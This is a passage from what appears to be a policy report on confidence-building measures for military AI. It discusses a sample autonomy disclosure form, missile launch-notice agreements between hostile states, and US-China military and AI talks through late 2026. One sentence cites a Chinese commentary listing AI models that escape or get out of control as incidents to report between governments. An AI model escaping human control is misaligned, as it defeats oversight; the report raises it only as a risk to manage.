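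Outsiders can check how many drones a state has, but the number doesn't show who approved the drones' new software or whether anyone tested it, which is a neighbour's main worry. Descriptions of how a state approves and tests its military AI seem more useful, though they are easy to fake. Some can be checked against other evidence, such as a published rule or an accident that the neighbour saw.

### What a one-page return on autonomy could contain

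The sample return below contains answers from an imaginary country. Like the biological declarations, it is annual and descriptive, but it is short enough for a small ministry to complete.

| Item | Imaginary answer | How others could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | Defence order 12 of March 2025, published; no changes this year | Read the order |
| Weapons covered | Any weapon that can attack a target no operator has approved | Compare it with other states' answers |
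| Who approves them | The deputy minister, before development and before fielding | Ask parliament or its auditors |
| Approvals this year | Two: one to defend ships, one to attack vehicles; no waivers | Compare with arms fairs, budgets and sightings |
| Legal reviews | Three completed, one published with deletions | Read the published review |
| Software updates that changed how a weapon selects targets | One; engineers retested the weapon and lawyers reviewed it again | Hardly at all without access to records |
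| Independent testing | An office of 60 people that reports to parliament | Read its reports |
| Accidents and near misses | One drone left its assigned area; grounded for six weeks | Compare with neighbours' radar and press reports |
| Contact for incidents | A named office with a telephone number | Call it |

The line on software updates would record the change that the Register omits. It is also the hardest to check, so a hostile government could write "none". A lie would still carry some risk, because an accident, a leak or a manufacturer's advertisement might later contradict it, and a false statement on the record is more embarrassing than silence. The line on accidents is easier to check. If a drone crossed the border in May and the return reported no incidents, the neighbour would know that at least one answer was wrong.

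The return should record what a weapon does rather than whether it is "autonomous". Otherwise a state could use a definition as narrow as China's and report nothing. Governments could still attach a list of their own terms. Puscas notes that OSCE states agreed in 2013 to share lists of national cyber security terms because they feared misunderstandings.

The table omits the number of weapons held, their failure rates and the conditions that make a drone turn back, because an enemy could use this information directly. Even the number of approvals could be sensitive for a country with a single secret project. Such a country might give a range or report the number a year late.

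Some governments already gather much of this information, for example in the Pentagon's yearly reports to Congress and the British Ministry of Defence's internal statements of assurance. To complete the return, these two countries would mostly have to decide which parts of existing documents to release.

CCW parties could attach the page to the compliance reports they already file each year. UNODA received 55 of these reports in 2024, from fewer than half of the parties. Keeping the form short might not raise that number much. Since 2017, states have been able to report their military spending to the UN as a single figure, but only four of the 57 that reported in 2024 did so.

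## Launch and exercise notices that continue between hostile states

The United States and Russia still warn each other before they test long-range missiles, although many governments do not fill in the UN's voluntary forms even in peacetime. They have done so since 1988, and they continued after Russia invaded Ukraine and after their last nuclear arms treaty expired. India and Pakistan also have agreements to notify each other, which have lasted through several crises. These notices all contain much less information than the Vienna Document calls for, which is probably a large part of why they have lasted.

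### The 1988 agreement

Satellites and radars can detect a missile launch quickly, but they cannot immediately show whether it is a test or an attack. In 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

Earlier American and Soviet rules covered only some launches. A 1971 agreement required notice only if a missile would leave the launching country's territory toward the other country. A 1972 naval agreement required warnings to ships and aircraft, but such warnings close an area without identifying the danger. The two countries then drafted a broader rule as part of START, a treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), their drafts were so similar that the United States proposed taking the rule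 out of the treaty. They signed it separately in Moscow on 31 May 1988, three years before they finished START.

The *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, published by the U.S. Department of State, has only six articles. Under it, if Russia plans to test an intercontinental missile on a Tuesday, it must give the United States at least 24 hours' notice of the date, the launch area and the area where the warhead will land. The notice is valid for four days, so Russia can postpone the test until Friday, or cancel it, without sending another message. For a launch from a submarine, Russia can name just a sea or a quarter of an ocean as the launch area. It also chooses how large an impact area to declare and does not have to identify the type of missile.

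The messages go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that the two countries agreed to set up in 1987. Translators and technical experts staff them and handle notices under many other arms agreements. Under a 1989 agreement, each country also uses its centre every year to announce one major exercise involving heavy bombers, at least 14 days ahead.

### What continued after 2022

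During its invasion of Ukraine, Russia kept sending launch notices through the centres. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) notes that the US government could cite these notices when people feared nuclear escalation.

In February 2023, Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The United States responded by withholding data on the status and location of its own missiles from 1 June. But Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said launch notices under the 1988 agreement would continue, China Daily reported.

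New START, the nuclear arms treaty between Russia and the United States, expired on 5 February 2026. Six months later, the two countries still had no dialogue on arms control, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). That same month, Russia's foreign ministry said they were still exchanging launch notices, the Russian broadcaster RT (2026) reported. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) also describes both countries as fulfilling their agreement to notify each other of launches.

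Most of the notices are confidential, so outsiders have to rely on such statements. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, found no reported disruption since 1988. Neither country has accused the other of breaking the agreement, so the study infers that the exchange continued after New START expired. This is reasonable, since each country can detect the other's launches and would have a motive to complain about a missing notice.

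In November 2024, Russia notified the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice could reassure Washington that the missile was not aimed at the United States. A launch notice reduces the risk that the country receiving it will respond by mistake, but it does not show that the launch is peaceful.

The agreement also leaves out cruise missiles. Шульга reports in *США, Україна та ще 39 країн закликали заздалегідь інформувати про пуски балістичних ракет* that Russia tested its nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile at least 13 times between 2017 and 2019 without notice.

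More ambitious plans failed. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. They also agreed to announce many more kinds of launch, including those of space rockets. Disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and taxes delayed the centre for years, and the two governments eventually gave up.

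### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, extended launch notices to many more countries. It has 145 members, including the United States, Russia and India, but not China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran or Israel. Members should announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the general class of missile and the launch window, area and direction. They should also report each year on their missile policies and the previous year's launches. The code sets no deadline for notices and does not define precisely which missiles count. Alberque and colleagues call compliance "spotty". Russia began sending notices in 2004 but suspended them in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any. The United States started only in 2010. Members keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how complete they are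 now.

In August 2026, after China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific, 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. In a statement published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, they argued that notices do not restrict any country's military development. China had told several governments beforehand, but the US State Department complained that the notice came only hours before the test and gave too little detail. China's ambassador rejected the statement and called his country's notices goodwill, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026).

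### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan limited their fighting in some ways long before they formally agreed to notify each other of launches and exercises. CLAWS's *Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan* (2025), from an Indian army think tank, describes an informal deal to keep both air forces out of a border skirmish in the Kutch desert. In the 1971 war, both countries refrained from bombing each other's cities and dams.

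In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed in writing not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. India held an exercise with more than 500,000 troops in 1986 and 1987, and manoeuvres during a crisis over Kashmir in 1990 raised fears of war. These two scares led the governments to sign two agreements on military activity near the border on 6 April 1991.

One of them requires notice of major exercises. It sets thresholds by the size of the formation, such as a division or a corps, and the notice period rises from 15 days for air exercises to 90 days for the largest land exercises. Major exercises near the border must not point their main force towards the other country.

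The other is the *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations*. It bars combat aircraft from flying within 10 kilometres of the other country's airspace, or within 5 kilometres when they use certain bases near the border. Each side must also give notice of air exercises or "any special air activity" close to the other's airspace, even if its aircraft will stay outside these distances. The text sets no minimum number of aircraft and does not mention uncrewed ones.

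India and Pakistan reached their agreement on missile tests in October 2005, working from a draft that India had given Pakistan the year before. The *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each country to give at least three days' notice before a five-day launch window opens. The missile must not cross the border or the Line of Control that divides Kashmir, and its planned impact area must be at least 75 kilometres from either. The sender fills in the dates on a short standard form and confirms that the test respects these limits. The form has no space for the missile's name, range, launch site or impact area. The agreement also requires separate warnings to pilots and ships, which give a better idea of where the missile will fly.

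| | United States and Russia, 1988 | India and Pakistan, 2005 | Hague Code, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 24 hours | At least three days before a five-day window | No deadline |
| Weapons covered | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea | Ballistic missiles and space rockets |
| Contents | Date, launch area, impact area | Dates and a promise to respect the distance limits | General class, launch window, launch area, direction |
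| Cruise missiles | No | No | No |

The Indian government told parliament that the 2005 agreement was meant to create "predictability and transparency of intent", according to India's Ministry of External Affairs. The agreement did not cover two air-defence missiles that India tested on the day of the signing, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. It also allows a country to launch several missiles in one window, which could hide an attack among tests. Officials in both capitals told Alberque and colleagues that the other side had failed to announce some tests it should have.

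### The missile that India launched by accident

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. India did not use its military hotline to warn Pakistan, and acknowledged the launch only about 48 hours later. It blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three air force officers. Some Pakistani leaders still believe India fired the missile on purpose, as a provocation or a test.

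Adding cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement would have helped only a little, because India could not have given three days' notice of an accidental launch. If India had routinely announced its cruise missile tests, Pakistan would at least have known that this launch was not a planned test, but not whether it was an accident or an attack.

Pakistan needed a call as soon as India knew that the missile had launched. The 1991 airspace agreement requires each side to investigate accidental violations promptly and tell the other air force the result "without delay", but it was written for aircraft. A 2007 agreement on accidents covers nuclear weapons, and the BrahMos was not carrying one. An autonomous drone that strayed across the border would raise the same problem, so an agreement to give notice of planned trials would also need to require each side to report accidents at once.

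### The fighting of May 2025 and the proposals since

India and Pakistan both used drones heavily when they fought in May 2025. Their agreement to notify each other of missile tests outlasted the fighting, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium listed it as operational in August 2026. It is unclear whether every notice arrived on time that spring, because the agreement makes the notices confidential, and there were already complaints about missing ones. The agreement would not have required notice of a drone trial.

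Some Indian experts want to go further. *Confidence-Building Measures for Responsible AI in the Military*, from the United Service Institution of India, a think tank with close links to the armed forces, proposes measures based on both what military AI can do and how states use it. A bilateral agreement on drone notices could be as formal as the one on missile tests, but it would not give Pakistan the binding rules on the weapons themselves that it has sought at the CCW.

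### Why these notices survived

The notices that continued concern events that the other side would probably see anyway, so the sender gives away few secrets. They also take little effort to send, because missile tests are fairly rare and a notice is a short message to an existing office.

The notices also reveal little about how well a weapon works. START required the two countries to share flight data from missile tests, including speed, acceleration and guidance behaviour, but those rules lapsed in 2009. New START, which limited the sharing to at most five launches a year, has now expired too, while the basic launch notices continued.

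Launch notices protect the sender as well as the receiver. If Russia launched an intercontinental missile without warning, American officers might have only minutes to decide whether it was an attack, and a mistake could destroy Russia too.

These conditions help explain why Russia kept the launch notices but stopped sending its Vienna Document data, which list bases and weapons that an enemy could attack. But the cases are few and all four countries have nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear war may matter more than the other three conditions together. Timing probably helped too, since an agreement separate from START could survive when the larger treaties ended.

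### Would notices of autonomous trials survive?

Most trials of autonomous systems would not be visible to a neighbouring state. Engineers do much of the work in simulation, and a neighbour would rarely notice a single drone hunting trucks at an inland range. It might see 200 drones near the border or a group of uncrewed boats in disputed waters, but it could not see whether software was choosing the targets. A hostile government has little reason to give notice that a system is autonomous, because the notice would reveal something the neighbour could not otherwise see.

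The workload depends on how many trials need a notice. A drone unit might fly every day and change its software every few weeks, so announcing every trial would quickly become a burden. Announcing only large trials near a border would take much less work, and one message could cover all the flights in a five-day window, as it can for missiles.

A notice that copied the Indian-Pakistani form could also reveal very little about performance. For example, it might state that up to 200 uncrewed aircraft will fly in a marked area between 3 and 8 March and stay at least 40 kilometres from the border. At 150 kilometres an hour, a drone that left the area would need at least 16 minutes to reach the border, which would give the two armies some time to talk. Knowing whether the drones will respond to radio commands would help the neighbour, but an enemy could also learn from this that the drones can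 work through jamming.

Shoker and colleagues cite the launch notices as a model for sharing the results of tests on military AI models, including attempts to make them fail. They argue that such results can show what a model does without revealing how it was built. But launch notices have lasted without disclosing what a missile can do, whereas test results would disclose what a model does, so the notices are weak evidence that rivals would keep exchanging test results during a war. Shoker and colleagues argue more convincingly that a state's claim that a malfunction caused an accident is easier to believe if the state had already disclosed the fault.

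Failing to announce a drone trial is usually less dangerous than failing to announce a missile launch. An army can shoot down an unannounced drone without killing a crew, and neither government is likely to mistake a single drone for the start of a nuclear war. The danger is greater if a large group of drones approaches an early-warning radar or a nuclear base, or if an uncrewed submarine follows a submarine that carries nuclear missiles. States have most reason to announce trials that could be mistaken for such operations.

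As a first step, India and Pakistan could agree that "special air activity" in their 1991 airspace agreement includes large drone trials near the border. Each would then have to announce these trials but would not have to describe the software.

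## Official military talks between the United States and China

The armed forces of the United States and China have held official talks under standing arrangements since 1998, but the two countries have no launch-notice agreement like the American-Russian one. A 2014 memorandum is the nearest they have come to committing to exchange doctrine. It provides for each side to tell the other about new defence policies and let it watch exercises. In 2026 the two governments also agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI, but they assigned it to trade and finance officials. No published agenda for the regular military talks mentions military AI.

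### The standing channels

The two defence ministries set up the maritime consultation mechanism in January 1998. They modelled it on the US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972, which bans particular manoeuvres, but the 1998 agreement only commits the two militaries to meet. Naval and air officers discuss close encounters once a year, and they can call a special meeting after an accident.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days after their emergency landing. In the first hours, American diplomats struggled to get Chinese officials to answer the phone. The two sides did not hold the special meeting under the 1998 agreement until September, so the agreement helped them discuss the crisis afterwards but not manage it.

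In November 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters between ships at sea, and a year later they extended the rules to aircraft. The rules rely on captains and pilots answering radio calls, so they do not suit uncrewed craft well. In December 2016, Chinese sailors took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines, within sight of the ship that was about to recover it. The Americans asked for it back by radio, but the Chinese ship sailed off with it. China returned the drone five days later and said its sailors had picked up an unidentified object that might endanger shipping.

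The defence policy coordination talks are for policy officials rather than ship and aircraft commanders. Mid-level officials from the Pentagon and the Chinese military's office for international cooperation plan the next year's contacts and exchange views on disputes such as Taiwan. The Pentagon's account of the January 2024 round mentions safety at sea, Ukraine and North Korea but not AI, although rules for autonomous weapons would be a natural topic for these talks.

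A crisis communication working group first met by video in October 2020. It deals with how the two militaries should contact each other in an emergency. They have had a direct telephone line since 2008, but neither side is required to answer.

### The 2014 memorandum on major military activities

The two governments announced the memorandum on notifying major military activities and the separate rules of behaviour during President Obama's visit to Beijing in November 2014. The memorandum is voluntary and works through annexes that the two sides can add one at a time. The first two cover policy papers and exercises. In 2015 the ministries added a third, on using the telephone line in a crisis. American officials also wanted an annex on missile launches, but the two sides never agreed on one.

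Under the annex on policy, each side tells the other about major developments in its security policy and strategy, such as a Chinese defence white paper or a new American defence strategy. Notice of a public paper is of little use by itself, because the other side's analysts can download the paper. The notice is more useful if it leads to a briefing, where a Chinese officer could ask, for example, what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means for a drone that searches for and attacks radars.

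The Pentagon could use the annex when it replaces Directive 3000.09, and could at least tell China whether the 2023 text is still in force. China could use it to present any rules it adopts for approving autonomous weapons. Neither step would need a new agreement. But each government decides which developments are important enough to announce, so the annex does not help much with documents a government wants to keep quiet, such as the revised American targeting doctrine.

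The annex on exercises lets each side invite the other to observe, but neither has to. The memorandum has no thresholds like those in the Vienna Document, so an exercise with 600 soldiers and 2,000 drones would qualify as easily as one with an armoured division.

There is little public evidence that the two governments have used either annex much, and none that they have used them for AI. They do not publish their notices, so some use may have gone unseen. The best-known Chinese visits to American exercises were arranged outside the annexes. Chinese ships joined RIMPAC, a large US-led naval exercise near Hawaii, in 2014 and 2016. In 2014 China also sent an uninvited intelligence ship to watch from outside the exercise. The Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to the 2018 exercise because China had placed weapons on islands in the South China Sea.

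American law also limits what the Pentagon can show Chinese forces. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000 bars contacts that would create a security risk by exposing them to advanced American capabilities, including reconnaissance, force projection and experiments in joint warfare. The law would probably allow a briefing on a published directive, but an invitation to a trial of autonomous drones would be much harder to justify.

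### The break of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China regards the island as its own territory, and on 5 August it announced eight countermeasures. Three cancelled military contacts: talks between regional commanders, the defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. The other five suspended cooperation in areas such as drug control and climate change.

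China did not withdraw from the 2014 memoranda, and the telephone line still existed. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary. That June the next minister, Li Shangfu, refused to meet Austin at a conference in Singapore. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 for buying Russian weapons, and China wanted the sanctions lifted first.

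When Presidents Biden and Xi met in California on 15 November 2023, they agreed to resume talks between senior officers, the defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. They also agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Press reports had predicted a joint pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and armed drones, but the leaders made none that day.

The defence policy talks resumed in Washington in January 2024, and the maritime talks in Hawaii in April. On 16 April Austin spoke to Dong Jun, who had replaced Li as defence minister. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes the call as one of many conversations between officials trying to improve the relationship.

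### Geneva and Lima

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials responsible for science, industry and economic planning. Neither government announced that anyone from its armed forces had attended.

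Both governments called the discussion constructive, but they stressed different complaints. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, which include limits on sales of advanced chips. They also said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and named no date for another round.

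Biden and Xi made more progress when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it later.

The nuclear commitment is narrow, because a state could follow it and still use AI to analyse warnings of an attack or to recommend a response, which an officer with a few minutes to decide might simply accept. Neither side offered a way to check compliance. Both governments also gave up fairly little, since no nuclear power is known to want a machine that decides alone to use nuclear weapons. Even so, it is the only statement about military AI that both governments have published in matching terms.

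Contacts between the militaries continued after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Hegseth met Dong in Kuala Lumpur that autumn and said afterwards that they had agreed to set up more channels for defusing problems.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, "strategic stability" usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first in a crisis, but in Beijing the phrase covered the whole relationship, including trade.

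The visit produced little on military AI. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counts few major new deals of any kind. The two governments did create a Board of Trade to bargain over "non-sensitive goods", a phrase that the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes excluded AI and military technology. Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* at Stanford were unsure how much the new consultation channels would achieve. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and saw the meeting as moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two governments.

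### Washington, September 2026

The first official conversation on AI since Geneva took place during trade negotiations in New York on 20 September, when the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in a single sentence. According to the Chinese state radio report *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026), it was the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism.

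Before the summit, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two sides were also discussing ways to improve their military communication channels. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results.

Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), which the Chinese military's website republished, lists eight points of consensus. The seventh sets up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November. A separate paragraph after the eight points covers a military memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported in English that the two militaries would sign it "as soon as possible". Neither text links the memorandum to AI.

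The American list describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use that name. The Chinese list still uses the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence.

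| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology, September | "Super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Dialogue, September | On risks and benefits; next meeting by November | On risks and benefits; next meeting in November |
| Incident channel, September | Yes | Yes |
| Military crisis communication, September | Faster work on it | A memorandum, to be signed as soon as possible |
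| AI in military decisions, November | According to Bessent, the presidents agreed that humans must be involved | No mention; Xi wants AI to stay under human control in general |

The difference in names could matter because "super intelligence" suggests the most advanced general models, while "artificial intelligence" also covers the simple image-recognition software in a drone. An American official might therefore think that the incident channel did not cover a drone's mistake, while a Chinese official thought it did. Berkowitz notes that the two governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

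A commentary on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gives some idea of what China wanted to settle in November. It was written by an account linked to Chinese state television and cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said there had been too little time in September to discuss specifics. The commentary proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. Its examples are models that escape or get out of control, and it does not mention weapons.

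### The talks of November 2026

The crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's office for international cooperation led the two delegations. The delegations discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly.

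The Pentagon calls these talks annual, but according to Global Times (2026), the Chinese defence ministry counted this meeting as only the fourth, six years after the group first met. The ministry's spokesperson said the two sides had discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed and how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentions AI or the signing of the new memorandum, and by early December there was no public report that anyone had signed it.

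The maritime talks followed in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that the officers reviewed how the two sides had applied the rules for sea and air encounters over the past year. They also agreed on an agenda for the 2027 working group but did not publish it. It may include uncrewed boats and aircraft, since both navies are buying them, but neither government has said so.

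Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the maritime talks were under way. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of what they had agreed:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
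- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved

The three versions would affect a truck-hunting drone very differently. The first would seem to forbid it, because the drone decides which truck to hit. The second might allow it if one attack on a truck is too small to be a major action. The third would certainly allow it, and even thousands like it, as long as a general had ordered the operation. No army is known to plan major operations without a human ordering them, so the third version would not change what armies do.

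The Chinese account also differs. In Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. The report does not mention military decisions, and it presents these measures as Xi's proposal rather than an agreement between the two presidents. According to the report, they did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

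Bessent may have described a real exchange that China chose to leave out, or he may have presented a general remark as an agreement. Either way, a commitment that only one side has announced is weak. If a Chinese drone fired without an operator's approval, American officials might accuse China of breaking a promise that China could say it never made. The Lima statement is narrower, but the United States can cite its Chinese text.

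### Whether the AI dialogue met

Trade negotiators seem to be running the dialogue due in November. Bessent has been its main public voice in Washington. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng led the September talks, and the commerce ministry announced that the first conversation on AI had taken place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the reporter to the department in charge without naming it, according to 华尔街见闻.

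Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share testing methods and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language report on the speech, the exchange would cover tests of advanced models before release. This is a civilian version of the exchange of test methods that experts have proposed for weapons. It could be somewhat useful to the armed forces, which increasingly build on commercial models, but a company's safety tests would not show how a drone behaves under jamming.

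A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, Abiri's column in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Abiri argues that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and wants the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

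By 5 December there was no public report that the dialogue had taken place. Officials may have held it quietly around the Shenzhen summit or missed the planned date. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which would be a natural occasion to announce a result or a new date. Neither government has named a military participant.

The two presidents also want different things from such talks. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A modest exchange of warnings could suit both, since it would not regulate AI.

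Both sets of talks could easily leave out military AI. Suppose a software fault sends an American uncrewed boat straight towards a Chinese destroyer. The AI channel would connect officials who probably know nothing about the boat, while the military line would connect officers who may have no agreed way to report a software fault. The new crisis memorandum could fix this with one sentence listing the failure of an uncrewed or AI-enabled system as a reason to call at once. The caller would need to say only that the approach was not deliberate and whether anyone could still stop the boat, without explaining the fault.

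### Contact as a reward

American officials usually argue that military talks protect against accidents and that both sides should continue them even when relations are bad. Chinese officials have tended to treat the talks as a result of good relations. They also suspect that safety arrangements encourage the United States to operate close to China by making it less risky. In Singapore in 2023, Li said that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away.

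Americans often accuse China of using military contact as a reward that it can withdraw. The accusation is fair, but the United States has done the same.

| Date | Who cut contact | Reason | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | United States | The killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square | Military exchanges and arms sales |
| 2001 | United States | The collision near Hainan | Most routine military contacts, for a time |
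| October 2008 | China | American arms sale to Taiwan | Several planned military exchanges |
| January 2010 | China | American arms sale to Taiwan | Most military visits |
| May 2018 | United States | Chinese weapons on South China Sea islands | China's invitation to RIMPAC |
| August 2022 | China | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Commanders' talks, defence policy talks and maritime meetings |
| July 2024 | China | American arms sales to Taiwan | Talks on nuclear arms control |

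China broke off contact in four of these seven cases, each time over Taiwan. Taiwan is also the most likely cause of a war between the two countries, so the talks tend to stop when the risk of war is rising. China's 2024 decision ended nuclear talks that the two sides had held only once, the previous November. A new dialogue on military AI would be just as easy to suspend.

Some evidence suggests that military talks reduce dangerous encounters. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. After the two presidents restored the talks in November 2023, American officials reported a clear fall. But interceptions had been rising for most of a year before China suspended the talks, so the suspension cannot have started the rise. Xi may also have ordered both the return to talks and the safer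 flying because he wanted better relations, in which case the meetings may have contributed little.

Talks can be useful even if they are sometimes suspended, because the two sides keep what they have already agreed. The 2014 rules stayed in place while meetings were suspended, and officers on both sides still knew which radio calls to make. A short written procedure for failures of uncrewed systems could also outlast a break. Discussions of doctrine would probably suffer more, because their purpose is to let the two sides ask questions in meetings.

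The 2026 summits gave some people hope that the pattern might change. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level and military talks as an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Chinese state television, in *中美达成八点成果共识 向世界释放哪些信号？* (2026), similarly described the new channels as a way to keep friction in one area from spreading to the whole relationship. China did not follow that approach in August 2022, when it stopped the maritime talks.

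Putting the AI dialogue under the trade mechanism might protect it, because none of the eight countermeasures of 2022 affected trade talks, and Bessent and He have strong reasons to keep meeting. But AI could also become something to bargain with. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and the presidents still had to settle the future of their tariff truce. If that truce broke down, the AI dialogue might end too.

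The maritime talks have a different weakness, which is that a dispute over Taiwan could disrupt them. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States to keep "doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations, according to Xiong. The next large American arms sale to Taiwan will show whether China is willing to go ahead with the 2027 working group.

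## What governments refuse to disclose, and why

American and Chinese officers have met for years with no public sign that they discuss how their weapons use AI. Governments seldom explain why they stay silent on such subjects. The best direct evidence of what they are willing to share is a small survey that UNIDIR conducted at a closed workshop in late May 2024.

### UNIDIR's survey of states

UNIDIR invited delegates from selected countries in every UN regional group and asked them about the ten measures on Puscas's list, six of which had two versions. The delegates scored each of the sixteen options twice, from 1 (none) to 4 (high). "Acceptability" meant how politically acceptable and feasible a measure was, and "impact" meant how much good it would do. Puscas reports these averages:

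| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in writing strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Exchanges between national experts on AI safety | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| A new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Publish an outline of how the state reviews weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pay for the training of weapons reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
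| Military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Military talks on uses of AI other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Support civilian research on AI safety at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Joint declarations on high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| A code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Publish good practice and lessons from testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
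| Stronger national controls against misuse | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| International expert meetings on misuse | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| A UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

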